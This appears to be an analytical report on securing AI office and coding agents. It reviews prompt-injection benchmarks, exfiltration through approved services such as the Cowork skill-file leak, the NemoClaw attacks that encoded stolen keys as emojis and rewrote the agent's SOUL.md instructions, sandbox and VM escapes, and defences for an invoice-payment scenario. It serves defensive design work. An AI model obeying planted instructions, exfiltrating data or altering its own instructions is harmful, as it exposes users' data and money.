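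Syros and colleagues ran an automated search for attacks on four web applications, using ten harmful goals, three language models and two agent programs. They found 44 working attacks. In three of these attacks, text planted in one application led the agent to do harm in another, and the researchers know of no earlier automated search that demonstrated this. The applications shared a simulated network in which an agent could move between services such as mail and a shop. Most older benchmarks isolated each site, so they could not have revealed such an attack.

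These three attacks matter most for the choice between a shared machine and separate accounts, since separation is meant to stop attacks from crossing between accounts. But the total of 44 depends on how long the search ran, so three out of 44 doesn't mean that 7% of real attacks would cross. SOPBench, which was designed to measure leaks between sites, gives better evidence on how often that happens.

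Benchmarks also differ in when they count an attack as successful. Iqbal's figure of 73.1% for an ordinary planner counts attacks that got past the planning stage, even if a later check would have caught them. Liao and colleagues count only attacks that caused harm. A reader who misses this difference when comparing the two will think that agents got much worse.

### When the user delivers the attack

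All these tests put the malicious text somewhere the agent reads. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, an employee pasted the malicious text in, and the attack worked in 24 of 25 runs.

The prompt arrived as the user's own message, which models are trained to follow. The injection detectors that Anthropic describes inspect the results of the agent's tools, so they would not be expected to check what the user typed. A checker that compares the agent's actions with the user's request would find that they match. It might still flag sending credentials to an unknown address, but only if it also checks for actions that are dangerous in themselves.

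Anthropic argues that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. Perhaps many would, but a careful one might have asked why a setup script needed to send the company's cloud keys to an outside address. It seems reasonable to want an agent to ask too.

OpenAI's 99.99% figure for direct attacks doesn't fill this gap, because it comes from tests in which users try to override a higher-priority instruction, which the employee wasn't doing.

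The 25 runs measured only how reliably Claude obeyed one prompt. They don't show how it would treat other prompts or how many employees would have pasted this one. When the security team posted the prompt in Slack to discuss it, a colleague pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. An attack that began by deceiving a user could therefore have continued as an ordinary injection, with no further effort from the attacker. The team added a marker to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked up the text.

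Fraud can succeed without any injected instruction. Iqbal describes a test in which researchers asked Comet to buy an Apple Watch from a fake Walmart site. In some runs, Comet entered the user's saved address and card details and completed the purchase within seconds, without asking for confirmation. The page contained no injected command, so a low injection success rate would not guarantee protection against this kind of fraud.

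### Injections on the live web

Iqbal notes that injections aimed at agents already appear on live websites. These sightings show that the threat is real, but not how often the injections succeed in hijacking an agent.

A count of injections found on public pages may greatly overstate the number of successful attacks. Many planted instructions will never reach an agent with access to anything worth stealing, and others will reach one but fail. Some also have modest aims. A hidden instruction in a CV, for example, is dishonest but doesn't endanger anyone's bank account.

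A scan of the public web could also understate the danger to signed-in agents, because it can't cover mailboxes, private chats or shared documents, where an attacker would go to reach a particular person's accounts. Successful attacks are also hard to count. Anthropic warns that once a poisoned page or file has led an agent to send data out, the log records only a successful, authorised request. The owner may never learn of the theft, so a lack of reported thefts is weak evidence that few have happened.

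This missing number matters a great deal for the shared machine. The earlier calculation with ten accounts assumed a 0.1% chance of a hijack per task, but published success rates are per attack. To convert between them, an owner needs to know what share of tasks will expose the agent to an attack.

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent carries out 1,000 tasks and one in 100 contains an attack. If each attack has a 0.1% chance of success, as in Anthropic's best results, the chance of at least one hijack is about 1%. Many owners would accept that risk, even with ten accounts on the machine. The chance rises to 25% at OpenAI's 2.87% success rate for indirect attacks, and to 72% at the 12.8% rate that Gray Swan's stronger attacker achieved against Fable 5.1 with detectors on.

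If only one task in 10,000 involves an attack, even that last figure falls to about 1.3%. An agent that reads a public support inbox and one that works in an internal payroll system could easily differ by that much, even with the same model.

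## Whether the boundaries hold in use

In 2026, security researchers got past many of the sandboxes that companies sell for agents. Often they could get data out by a route the owner had approved, so they didn't have to break out of the machine.

### Data that leaves by a permitted path

When Anthropic released Claude Cowork in January 2026, Claude's code ran in a virtual machine that could contact only a short list of sites. Two days later, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* described a way to steal files from Cowork. Willison (2026) called the method a "creative workaround".

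In the demonstration, a user connected a folder of confidential property documents to Cowork and uploaded a Word document that was supposedly a "skill", a file that tells Claude how to do a particular job. The Word document contained instructions hidden from the user and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. When the user asked Claude to analyse the folder using the skill, Claude uploaded a loan estimate to the attacker's account. Cowork never asked the user to approve anything. The attacker could then ask Claude questions about the estimate, which included financial figures and parts of social security numbers.

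This demonstration used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Claude Opus 4.5 was better at resisting injections, but it leaked customer records the same way in another test.

Cowork's network proxy let the upload through because the destination was approved. "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated," Anthropic later wrote. Before Cowork existed, the security researcher Johann Rehberger had reported the same weakness in Claude's chat service to Anthropic. According to PromptArmor, Anthropic acknowledged the report but didn't fix the problem.

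Anthropic eventually fixed the flaw by adding a second proxy that accepts only the virtual machine's own session token and blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere. The proxy runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. An attacker who took full control of the virtual machine could presumably interfere with the proxy, so the fix is stronger against a hijacked agent than against one that has also gained administrator rights.

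When Anthropic allowed access to its own service, it in effect allowed uploads to any Anthropic account, so it now treats allowing a site as permission to use every function there. The same is true of most services an office agent needs. For example, an owner who allows a file store also allows sharing files with outsiders. In the attack on Superhuman's mail assistant, permission to load images from a Google address also allowed submissions to an attacker's form.

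Narrower permissions help. *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* (Tuttle, 2026) describes the firewall that the cloud company Vercel uses for its sandboxes. An owner can allow a single storage folder instead of a whole cloud network, or one type of request to one address. Permissions can also be temporary, so an agent can download software during setup and lose that access before it runs untrusted code.

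However, the firewall has to decrypt a connection to check more than its destination. It does this only for sites where the owner has set a rule that requires it, and otherwise reads just the site's name. Even a rule about types of request might have missed the Cowork leak, because uploading a file to Anthropic was normal and only the account was wrong.

In *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, Smalley (2026) reported in October that the security startup AIR had found another gap in Vercel's product, a flaw in its network filter. The flaw involved digital certificates, which computers use to prove their identity to each other. AIR designed one that caused an approved server to contact the attacker's server and pass data to it. The sandbox itself had contacted only the approved server, so the filter had nothing to block.

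The flaw appeared to be old, and although AIR found no evidence that anyone had exploited it, AIR couldn't rule that out. Vercel told AIR it needed time because it didn't yet know how to fix the flaw. An owner can choose which servers an agent contacts but has much less control over what those servers do next.

Credential brokers can also send secrets to the wrong place. Docker Sandboxes, a tool for running coding agents in isolation, adds a developer's real keys to approved requests. Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998* describes a flaw that could let a kit, an add-on for an agent, send those keys to an attacker after the developer approved it once.

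SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) explains that Docker recorded the approved destinations but didn't check them again on later runs. If an attacker released a malicious update to the kit, Docker would keep the key out of the sandbox but add it to requests bound for the attacker's server without asking again. Docker didn't record in its security logs that it had added the key. The flaw affected keys for 13 services, and Docker fixed it on 30 November.

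The Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch* warns that Cowork's web search and web fetch tools bypass its network egress controls. Anthropic documents this, but an owner who sets a strict allowlist could easily miss it and assume Claude can't read the open web. The Alliance recommends turning web search off unless a task needs it.

### Programs that trust the agent's files

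A coding agent's sandbox typically lets it write to one project folder and protects the rest of the computer. But programs outside the sandbox also read that folder. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes seven ways around the sandbox limits of four coding agents: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent only had to write something that a trusted program would later run, load or treat as safe.

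In one case, an agent in Cursor changed a file in a project's Python setup, which its sandbox allowed. A Cursor extension running outside the sandbox later executed the file while looking for a copy of Python to use. The agent's code then ran with the user's permissions, even though the agent had followed all its rules.

The researchers found four general weaknesses and recommended repairs for each:

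| Weakness | Why it fails | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The sandbox allows everything except a list of dangerous operations | Nobody can list every dangerous feature of an operating system | Block everything by default and allow only what the work needs |
| Other programs run project settings as code | The agent can write the settings, and a program outside the sandbox acts on them | Ask the user before the agent changes such files, and put helper programs under the agent's limits |
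| The agent can use certain commands without approval, based on their names | A command that normally only reads files may do much more with particular options | Check the whole command and its possible effects |
| The agent can contact powerful background services | A service outside the sandbox can do things the agent can't | Block these services unless the task needs them |

Software makers fixed five of the seven problems. Google accepted the other two, both in Antigravity, as valid vulnerabilities but considered them hard to exploit. Cohen and colleagues published the work for Pillar Security, which sells software to monitor this kind of activity, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but the fixes are good evidence that the flaws were real.

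Claude Code had a related problem. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws that let code run before the user had consented. In the simplest case, a developer downloaded a project whose settings file contained an attacker's command. Claude Code ran the command while starting up, before it asked whether the developer trusted the folder. Anthropic has since changed Claude Code to read these settings only after the user has agreed.

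All these cases involve programmers' tools. A programmer's project folder is full of files that other software runs, while an office folder usually contains fewer. But spreadsheets can include macros, small programs that may run when a colleague opens the file, so a hijacked office agent might be able to use the same approach.

### A manipulated agent inside a working sandbox

NVIDIA built NemoClaw to run OpenClaw agents inside a sandbox. *How prompt injection broke Nvidia's sandboxed OpenClaw agent*, from the technology newsletter bdtechtalks, describes two attacks on NemoClaw by the security firm Lasso, neither of which required the agent to leave the sandbox.

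The first attack used a malicious software package, which the agent installed during an ordinary task. The package led the agent to read a file of access keys and send it out, disguised as a string of emojis that automatic scanners didn't recognise. NemoClaw identified the package's script as malicious only after the keys had been sent.

In the second attack, a planted text file led the agent to rewrite SOUL.md, where OpenClaw keeps the agent's standing instructions. OpenClaw loads this file at the start of every session, so the attacker's changes stayed in effect after the original task ended.

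NVIDIA replied that both attacks were outside the scope of its bug bounty programme because the sandbox had behaved as configured. Nothing had escaped the sandbox, but NVIDIA's own security guidance says that an agent shouldn't be able to change its configuration files, even inside the workspace, and Lasso's agent did. Noy Pearl, a researcher at Lasso, argues that NVIDIA's reply would be reasonable for an ordinary program but not for an agent, because an agent's behaviour depends on whatever text it reads.

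Making SOUL.md read-only would prevent the second attack, but many users want their agent to update its own instructions as it learns what they like. Pearl accepts that locking the file would make OpenClaw safer but less convenient to use.

Pearl would concentrate the checks where data leaves the sandbox. An owner can restore damaged files from a saved copy but can't recall data that has gone out. The sandbox would track which sensitive files the agent has read and block data derived from them if it is going to an unknown server. In unclear cases, a second model, shown only the user's request and the outgoing data, would judge whether they match. This would probably help, but well-disguised data might fool the second model as well as the scanners.

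The sandbox still reduced the damage. Pearl notes that without it, the same attack on a developer's own machine could have exposed the developer's files, cloud credentials and browser cookies.

### Whether a virtual machine can hold an agent

As of May 2026, Anthropic had found that established hypervisors held but its own additions failed. According to Schneier, Trail of Bits tested the hacking model GPT-5.6-Cyber in August and concluded from its success rate and methods that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain such a model.

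The two findings are compatible because Anthropic was describing the failures it had seen in its own products, while Trail of Bits was testing what a model with strong hacking skills could do. Later cases give some support to both.

In July, *Claude Cowork escaped sandbox on Mac, had full access to all files* (Lovejoy, 2026) reported that security researchers had demonstrated an escape from Cowork's local sandbox. According to *Claude несподівано отримав повний доступ до Mac* (InternetUA, 2026), researchers at Accomplish AI connected one folder to Cowork and sent a single short message. The agent then read and changed files across the Mac without asking for permission, using a flaw in the Linux kernel that developers had fixed in mid-June.

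Macs don't use the Linux kernel, so the flaw must have been in the kernel inside Cowork's virtual machine. Controlling that kernel shouldn't have been enough to reach the rest of the Mac. But one recommended precaution was to share only selected folders with the virtual machine, as read-only. This suggests Cowork had shared much more of the disk and relied on limits inside the virtual machine to hide the rest.

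If so, the failure was in Anthropic's configuration, not the hypervisor, which fits the company's view that custom parts are the weakest. This is harder to reconcile with its statement in May that only the chosen workspace and a settings folder on the host were visible.

Anthropic acknowledged the problem but didn't release a fix for local sessions. It made the cloud the default instead, and in October it stopped offering new local tasks on individual plans. SC Media's *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic's Claude Cowork sandbox* (2026) reported another finding, in Cowork for Windows. Anthropic disputes it because the attacker would already need to be running code on the user's computer.

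A flaw announced in October is stronger evidence against relying on ordinary virtual machines. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) describes how Paulos Yibelo, of the security firm pwn.ai, read a host's memory from inside one of Vercel's live sandboxes. Each network packet could return about 32 bytes, so reading a megabyte would take about 33,000 packets, and the attacker could keep sending them.

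Yibelo also crashed a host and took control of one, but only on lab machines set up to match Vercel's. Vercel said none of the reports it received showed anyone reading a customer's files or secrets. Nobody has reported a real attack, and Linux developers have since merged a fix.

Vercel's sandboxes are Firecracker microVMs. The flaw was in the networking code of the host's Linux kernel, not in Firecracker. A virtual machine depends on that code as well as on its hypervisor, so the boundary can fail even when the hypervisor has no flaw.

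Yibelo found the flaw during a two-week competition in which Vercel (2026) offered up to $1 million for ways to break its sandbox. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reasoning, while Yibelo's team directed it and tested the results. This supports Trail of Bits' concern about capable models, although experts were guiding the model. Vercel's chief technology officer had earlier tested the sandbox with an open-weight model without safeguards. The model didn't escape, but it mapped the kernel inside the sandbox and built its own virtual machine to test ideas.

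### What an escape would add for an office assistant

An attacker who has hijacked an AI office assistant may have no reason to escape the sandbox. If the attacker wants the user's mail, the assistant can already reach it through the signed-in browser. Data got out without an escape in both the Cowork file leak and Anthropic's phishing exercise. Tuttle argues that without egress control, isolating a process does not contain its consequences.

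The Cloud Security Alliance points out that Cowork can also run tasks on a schedule. A hijacked agent could create a task that sends out sensitive files every night without any further injection. A stronger virtual machine wouldn't prevent this.

Escapes matter more if the agent has a terminal and can run code. The agent might not need hacking skills, because an attacker could supply ready-made code for a known flaw. The Mac escape used a flaw that already had a fix, so installing updates promptly is an easy and useful precaution.

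Escapes also matter when agents share a host. In a cloud service, one customer's agent might escape its sandbox and read another customer's session cookies from the host's memory, even if nobody has hijacked that other customer's agent. Vercel's competition reserved its highest reward, $50,000, for reports showing how to read or change another customer's data.

A company may keep its accounts apart by giving each one its own virtual machine. If all the machines run on one host, an agent that escapes from the machine handling public support tickets could reach the one signed in to payroll. The company could avoid this by running the payroll agent on a separate host.

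## The same task under each arrangement, and what each costs

Suppose a company uses an agent to handle supplier invoices. An invoice for $4,200 arrives by email as a PDF. The agent has to check it against the supplier's record in the accounting system, pay it from the company's bank account and save it in a shared folder. The task uses four accounts: mail, accounting, the bank and file storage.

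An attacker posing as a real supplier sent this invoice. Hidden text in the PDF instructs the agent to pay a different bank account and to forward the past month's mail to an outside address. This comparison assumes the agent obeys, so the outcome depends only on the protections around it.

The attacker may be able to insert a false payee without hidden text, just by printing the wrong account number on the invoice, which sometimes fools human clerks too. Checking the number against the supplier's record should catch this, but a hijacked agent can skip the check or, if it has permission to edit the record, change the number there first.

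### On one signed-in computer

The agent can reach all four accounts and any other signed-in account, such as payroll. An automatic checker like the one in Claude Code compares each action with the user's request. Forwarding a month of mail is unrelated to paying an invoice, so the checker has a good chance of blocking it. But the user did ask for a $4,200 payment, and a checker that can't see the supplier's record can't detect that the account number is wrong.

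The user is then the last protection. A payment prompt helps only if the user checks the account number against a source other than the invoice. A user who sees the right supplier name and amount will probably approve the payment.

Trail of Bits suggests showing users the exact text that the model receives from an attachment, which would reveal the hidden instructions. The firm doubts that people would read long documents this way, but an invoice is short. The preview wouldn't reveal that a visible account number is false.

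This arrangement takes the least work to set up, but its detectors can flag many harmless pages. None of the five injection detectors that Wang and colleagues tested had both few misses and few false alarms. One of them, WebSentinel, missed at most 1% of pages with injections but flagged 6% of clean GitHub pages and 44% of clean Google Forms.

### On a sealed machine

Now the agent works in a virtual machine that can contact only the four services. The user's laptop is protected from malware in the PDF, and the agent can't upload mail directly to the attacker's server. But both harms can still happen through approved services. The mail provider delivers the forwarded messages, and the bank sends the money.

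A stricter version has no accounts on the machine. A person copies the invoice and the supplier's record into a folder, the agent compares them, and the person pays and files the invoice. The agent can't forward mail or pay anyone, though it could still put a false account number in its summary. This is much safer, but the person does most of the work.

### With the accounts apart

Giving each account its own browser profile doesn't stop the forwarding, because the invoice and the other mail are in the same account. A rule limiting the agent's actions can stop it. The agent needs to read mail for this task but not to send any, so CELLMATE could block the request to send even after the agent has clicked "Forward".

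The user would have to name the four services in the request and confirm the rules. Choosing the right sites seems fairly easy for a model. When Meng and colleagues gave three models tasks that named two or three sites, each model identified the full set at least 99% of the time.

The false payee still gets through, because the rules have to allow a payment. A $5,000 limit wouldn't stop a $4,200 payment to the wrong account. The agent could also copy a few words of private mail into the payment reference, where the payee could read them.

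Rules that track data do better, but they treat genuine and fake invoices alike. Trail of Bits' proposed rule would block the payment, since the agent would already have read from several origins. SOPGuard would show a prompt when the agent copied the account number from the mail to the bank. SPIDES would require approval because untrusted data had influenced a transfer of money.

Among other attacks, Zverev and colleagues tested six that used false data instead of instructions. Across five models, these succeeded in 40–80% of runs with no defence and 30–50% with SOPGuard. They also tested the method from *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026), which hides untrusted text from the main model and lets a separate model answer narrow questions about it. It stopped every planted instruction, but the false-data attacks still succeeded 43–63% of the time.

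SPIDES stopped all six attacks, but another model played the user. That model judged whether the attacker's data had influenced each action that needed approval, and refused the action if it had. Most users would do this less well, since a bookkeeper, for example, would have to judge from an account number.

### A payee list

The company can guard against the false payee by keeping a list of approved bank accounts. If someone wrote a description of the bank's requests, CELLMATE could check the account number in each payment request against the list, much as it enforces a spending limit. The list has to be stored where the agent can't change it, or a hijacked agent could add the attacker's account before paying it.

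The agent could also take the account number from the supplier's record instead of the invoice. In the design by Foerster and colleagues, the planner could make this a fixed step and include no step for forwarding mail. But a false invoice could still make the agent pay too much or look up the wrong supplier.

When a supplier really does change banks, a person should confirm the new details by calling a phone number already on file. This is a good use of human attention because such changes are rare and the call gives the person an independent check.

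### With limited credentials

Here the agent has its own mailbox, which receives only invoices and can't send messages. It can read but not change supplier records, save files in one folder, and pay only accounts that a person has already added at the bank.

The mail service blocks all forwarding, and the mailbox doesn't contain the company's other mail. The bank rejects payments to the attacker's account. These limits hold whatever the agent clicks, but a hijacked agent could still pay a real supplier twice or too much.

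The bank might instead offer a login that can prepare payments for a person to release. That person then has to compare each account number with the supplier's record. If the bank offers only full access, the company would do better to have a person make the payments.

### All four together

A careful company could combine these protections. The agent would use its limited accounts from a sealed machine, with rules on its actions and the usual training and detectors. A person would approve large payments and any change to a supplier's bank details.

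The attacker could no longer get the mail or the money through the agent alone, but they could still try to persuade the person to accept new bank details. A dishonest supplier already on the list could invoice for goods it never delivered, and the agent might pay if the amount was small.

The agent can also make mistakes with no attacker involved. *OSWorld 2.0* (June 2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, found that the best agent it tested, running Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of them. Common failures included skipping checks and guessing instead of asking the user. Newer models may well do better, but a payee list also protects against an agent that forgets to check the supplier's record.

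| Arrangement | What a hijacked agent can reach | Forwarding other mail | Paying a false payee | What people must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One signed-in computer | Every signed-in account | A checker may block it | Succeeds unless the user notices | Check the account number on each payment |
| Sealed machine | The four accounts | Succeeds through the mail service | Succeeds through the bank | List the allowed sites and sign in on the machine |
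| Separate accounts with rules on actions | Permitted actions in the four accounts | The browser refuses to send | Succeeds without a payee list or a good check | Name the sites, confirm the rules and maintain them |
| Limited credentials | The invoice mailbox, supplier records, approved payees and one folder | The mail service refuses | The bank refuses | Set up the accounts and approve new payees |
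| All four | As with limited credentials, from a sealed machine | The browser and the mail service refuse | The bank refuses | Maintain all of this, and check large payments and new bank details |

### How many tasks need several accounts

How much separation hinders an agent depends on how many of its tasks need more than one account. In *OSWorld 2.0*, 64.8% of the 108 tasks require two or more applications or services. The share rises to 75.9% when it includes everything the agents used in practice, so strict limits could also interrupt agents that take a roundabout route. In one sample task, which closely resembles the invoice task, the agent has to file an expense claim by finding evidence in Gmail and a Chase bank account, then entering it in a reimbursement portal.

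*WindowsWorld* (2026), a benchmark of office work on Windows, has an even higher share, with 77.9% of its 181 tasks involving two or more applications. It reports shares of 27.4% for the original OSWorld and 9.5% for AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks.

These shares mostly reflect what the benchmarks' designers wanted to test. The newer benchmarks deliberately include long tasks that cross applications, and the *OSWorld 2.0* team wrote about 90% of the benchmark's tasks itself, drawing on tutorials, online discussions and its own work. The benchmarks also count applications rather than accounts, and copying a table from Excel into an email uses two applications but perhaps only one online account. The figures show that tasks like the invoice are easy to find, but they don't measure what share of an office's work such tasks make up.

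### What isolation does to task success

The results depend heavily on the design and the task. Under the strictest design, by Foerster and colleagues, the model failed almost half of the tasks it could otherwise do, even with five attempts at each. SPIDES completed 92–99% of tasks like the invoice, where the right action depends on something the agent reads along the way, compared with 73–100% for undefended agents. However, the simulated user in the SPIDES tests approved every request.

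Most of SPIDES's losses came on tasks where the agent didn't need private or untrusted data to choose its actions. With GPT-5.6 Terra, for example, the success rate on these tasks fell from 83.9% to 69.8%.

Results for the same method can also differ between studies. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* reports that masking preserved task success in its own tests but raised the cost of a task by up to 1.84 times. When Zverev and colleagues tried masking with GPT-5.6 Terra on the tasks just mentioned, success fell from 83.9% to 33.7%.

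A likely reason is that the separate model could return a number or a choice from a list, but not free text, so it could report the invoice's amount but not a new supplier's name. When the researchers let it pass along text that the main model couldn't see, success rose to 68.8%.

The extra computing is cheap by comparison. Iqbal found that examining page elements one at a time took a median of 55 model calls per task instead of one, which roughly doubled the cost of a task but added only about a quarter of a cent. Planning also became much slower, though running the calls in parallel could remove most of the delay.

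### Sign-ins, prompts and rules

People's time is probably the larger cost. Suppose the company pays 50 invoices a day. If the agent starts each one in an empty browser, someone has to sign in to four accounts for every invoice, or 200 times a day. Signing in to each account once every morning reduces that to four, but a malicious invoice at nine o'clock could then affect the rest of the day's work.

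SPIDES needed an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, which would mean 92 a day if invoices were typical. Anthropic's paid testers were approving almost every dangerous command after 50 prompts. With a payee list, the company could limit prompts to large payments and new bank details. If one invoice in 50 had new details, someone would make one phone call a day.

The list moves work from the person approving payments to the person maintaining the rules, who has to add suppliers, remove old ones and update the description of the bank's requests when its website changes. An outdated rule may only stop a payment, which is annoying but safe. It is more dangerous to give the agent broad access because the narrow rule keeps failing.

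### What administrators can't see

Isolation also makes an agent harder for a company to monitor. Claude Cowork's virtual machine keeps out companies' endpoint detection and response (EDR) software. In May 2026, Anthropic could offer administrators only event logs to retrieve afterwards, not live monitoring.

In June, Anthropic was still telling administrators that Cowork activity didn't appear in its audit logs, data exports or Compliance API. Companies use the Compliance API to collect records of how employees use Claude.

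The records have improved since then. Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* describes a real-time event stream that a company can send to its own security tools. The stream includes each tool Claude uses and whether a user approved the action. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announces full session transcripts, in beta for Enterprise customers.

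By default, the live stream leaves out prompts, responses and the details Claude gives to tools. In the invoice example, an administrator might see that Claude had used a payment tool successfully but not which account it had paid. The company can turn on more detail for sessions that start in the desktop app, but not for those that start on the web or a phone. The transcripts contain more, but someone has to collect and read them, which may not happen until after the money is gone.

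Neither record replaces EDR software. Both records cover what Claude did through its tools, so they may not show what a malicious program did after Claude started it. Anthropic confirms that EDR software still can't inspect the local virtual machine, and it can't observe cloud sessions either, because they don't run on the customer's computers.

Administrators also have to turn on recording in advance. Anthropic warns in its training for administrators that they can't later recover records of what employees did before recording began. A company that first looks for the logs after a false payment may find none.
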